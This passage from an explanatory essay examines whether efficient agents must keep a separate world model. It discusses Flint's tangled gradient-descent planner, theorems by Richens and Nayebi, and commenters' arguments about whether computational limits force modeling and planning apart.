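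For example, a controller has to set a heater's power. The ideal setting is 3 kilowatts if the room is drafty and 1 kilowatt if it is well insulated. Based on the evidence, these possibilities have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The penalty for an error is its square. An ordinary planner would store the two weights and calculate the best compromise, 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 kilowatts.

Flint's planner can start at zero. In each round, the drafty model moves the setting up by 8 percent of its distance from 3, and the insulated model moves it by 2 percent of its distance from 1. The setting is 0.26 kilowatts after one round, 1.69 after ten and 2.59 after fifty. The planner uses each weight to make a change and then discards it, so its memory never contains a settled belief about the room. (If it samples only some of the models in each round, the setting jumps around, and the changes have to shrink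 over time for it to settle.)

Flint originally claimed that the construction works if modeling and planning both use some kind of gradient descent, the method of small improvements used here. He later claimed more broadly that for every agent with separate parts there is an equally good one without them. The construction doesn't support the broader claim, because it covers only planners that improve their plans gradually, and the tangled version reaches the same plan only "in the limit of time". Flint acknowledged from the start that the tangled version would generally need more computation.

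A commenter called Q Home asked how a planner could use world models without first finding good ones, and suggested that it must do some modeling independently of the planning and keep at least a pointer to the best models. The planner doesn't need a pointer, because it can sample bad models along with good ones and give the bad ones almost no weight. The point about independent modeling is harder to answer, because the program still contains one routine that proposes and scores models and another that changes the plan, and it stores the current plan separately from both. In this simple form, Flint's planner has no stored world model, but its *procedure* for modeling is easy to find. Flint suspects that he could tangle modeling and planning further, until nobody could say objectively whether the program forms a world model at all.

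With a procedure for modeling but no stored model, the planner probably meets Dovetail's definition of structure but not Wentworth's.

### Present, used or separate

A theorem about world models could have any of three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

1. Information about how the environment responds to actions is present, so that someone who has the policy can recover it.
2. The policy uses the information to choose its actions.
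3. The information sits in a separate part, which the rest of the policy consults.

Flint's planner fits the first two but not the third. The policy's goal is less of a problem, because a policy that faces many goals receives each one as an input and has to represent it somehow to respond to it. That representation follows from how the tests work and is not evidence that the policy has a goal of its own.

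The extraction theorem of Richens and colleagues reaches the first conclusion, but its assumptions don't fit the current schema. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible mistakes, and the goals in its proof have no deadline. A tester could instead use reversible mistakes that greatly reduce the reward. If a wrong turn sends the policy back 1,000 moves and each move reduces the remaining reward by 1 percent, almost none of the reward is left, but every state is still reachable. The tester could then set both the theorem's untimed bets and timed tasks that require finding a route. Competence at the bets would guarantee that the information is present. The timed tasks would exclude the random walk and the policy that stores only switching points.

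Nayebi's memory theorem gives a partial argument for the second conclusion. It assumes that the past affects the policy's choices only through its memory. Suppose the right answer is "yes" after one history and "no" after another, each with a margin of at least 0.3, and the policy's regret is at most 10 percent after each. The policy then gives the wrong answer at most 13 percent of the time. Swapping the two memories would lower the chance of "yes" after the first history from at least 87 percent to at most 13 percent, so the policy's choices must depend on the contents of its memory.

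This is a weak kind of use, because a table indexed by memory has it too. A planner, by contrast, reuses a single stored fact, such as the odds of getting through the sticky door, in many decisions. The length limit gives some reason to expect such reuse. If the fact bears on 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, storing every answer takes 1,000 bits, while storing a rough probability takes about four, plus a procedure that all the decisions share. But nobody has shown that every short policy that passes the tests reuses facts like this.

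The schema can't support the third conclusion for every policy. Nayebi has a result on "informational modularity", which may sound like a proof of separation. It applies when the tests fall into blocks, such as questions about doors and questions about lamps. If a block makes up a share p of the tests and the average regret is δ̄, the probability that the policy's memory confuses two histories that a test in that block would separate is at most

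2δ̄ / (p × c), where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

With an average regret of 3 percent and γ = 0.3, the formula gives a limit of 16 percent for a block that makes up half of the tests. For a block that makes up 5 percent, it gives 160 percent, which is no limit. Even with zero regret, the result requires only that the memory keep the distinctions that each block needs. A memory that holds one of four symbols, one for each combination of an open or closed door and a lit or unlit lamp, meets this requirement without separate parts for the door and the lamp.

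Nayebi's theorem that two efficient memories must match has a similar limitation, because it allows any reversible relabeling. A relabeling can mix or separate the information about the door and the lamp, and both versions count as the same memory under the theorem. Proving separation would require a premise that distinguishes the mixed and separated versions, such as a limit on length or computing time.

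### Whether efficiency forces separation

Flint suggests it would be very interesting to show that the most computationally efficient version of his planner must separate modeling from planning. The schema can express this idea through the time limit C.

A limit on computing time does count against his own construction. Suppose only one sampled model in 1,000 fits the evidence, and improving a plan takes 500 rounds. A planner that samples 1,000 models in each round has to score 500,000 models for each decision. A planner that keeps the first good model it finds scores about 1,000 and can reuse the result until new evidence arrives. Over 100 decisions with no new evidence, the first planner scores 50 million models and the second still scores only about 1,000. A suitable limit on computing time would exclude the tangled version, which resamples in every round, and admit the version that reuses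 its model.

Reuse matters even more when the goals change. For 100 environments and 1,000 goals, a policy that stores a plan for each combination needs 100,000 plans. A policy that stores environments and goals separately needs 100 models, 1,000 goals and a planner. In the same comments, Thane Ruthenis expects that if systems with limited memory and computing power keep meeting new kinds of attack, they will converge on general methods for extracting solutions from a world model, whatever the goal. (His argument that such a system needs a world model is less useful, because he counts any process that predicts and offsets outside influences as a world model by definition.) Flint's robot factory fits this pattern, since a distinct model and planner appeared when he made the factory faster.

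These arguments favor storing a world model and reusing it, but a policy can do that without keeping the model in a separate component. Programmers often speed up code by merging two steps so the code handles the data only once. Leela's network seems to represent future moves in the same layers that evaluate the position, and it chooses a move in a single pass. Q Home points out that the same heuristics might work for both prediction and search. Another commenter, Tor Økland Barstad, adds that a powerful optimizer could convert its problem into a different one and search for a solution to that instead. For example, a program could translate a maze into a logical formula and look for values that satisfy it. The search itself would not use a model of corridors and junctions.

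Counting programs gives separation some support. Suppose we add a routine to a planner that scrambles its separate world model using a key, so that no part of memory holds the model in readable form. If the routine takes 200 bits and the key 1,000, each scrambled version is 1,200 bits longer than the original. There are 2^1,000 keys, so together the scrambled versions appear in random draws 2^200 times less often than the original. Deliberately tangled planners are therefore rare, but the argument does not apply to policies that are tangled because sharing work between the two tasks makes them shorter.

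Flint also observes that a general program for modeling and planning, connected to real sensors and motors, would do almost nothing interesting because it would be too slow. Having the right parts is therefore not enough to steer the world, and a policy may have to partly merge them to act in time. To prove that efficiency requires separate parts, one would have to show that every policy without them exceeds L or C on tests that some policy with them passes. The hardness results for small, fast policies can't establish this, because planners with and without separate parts can compute the same thing equally quickly.
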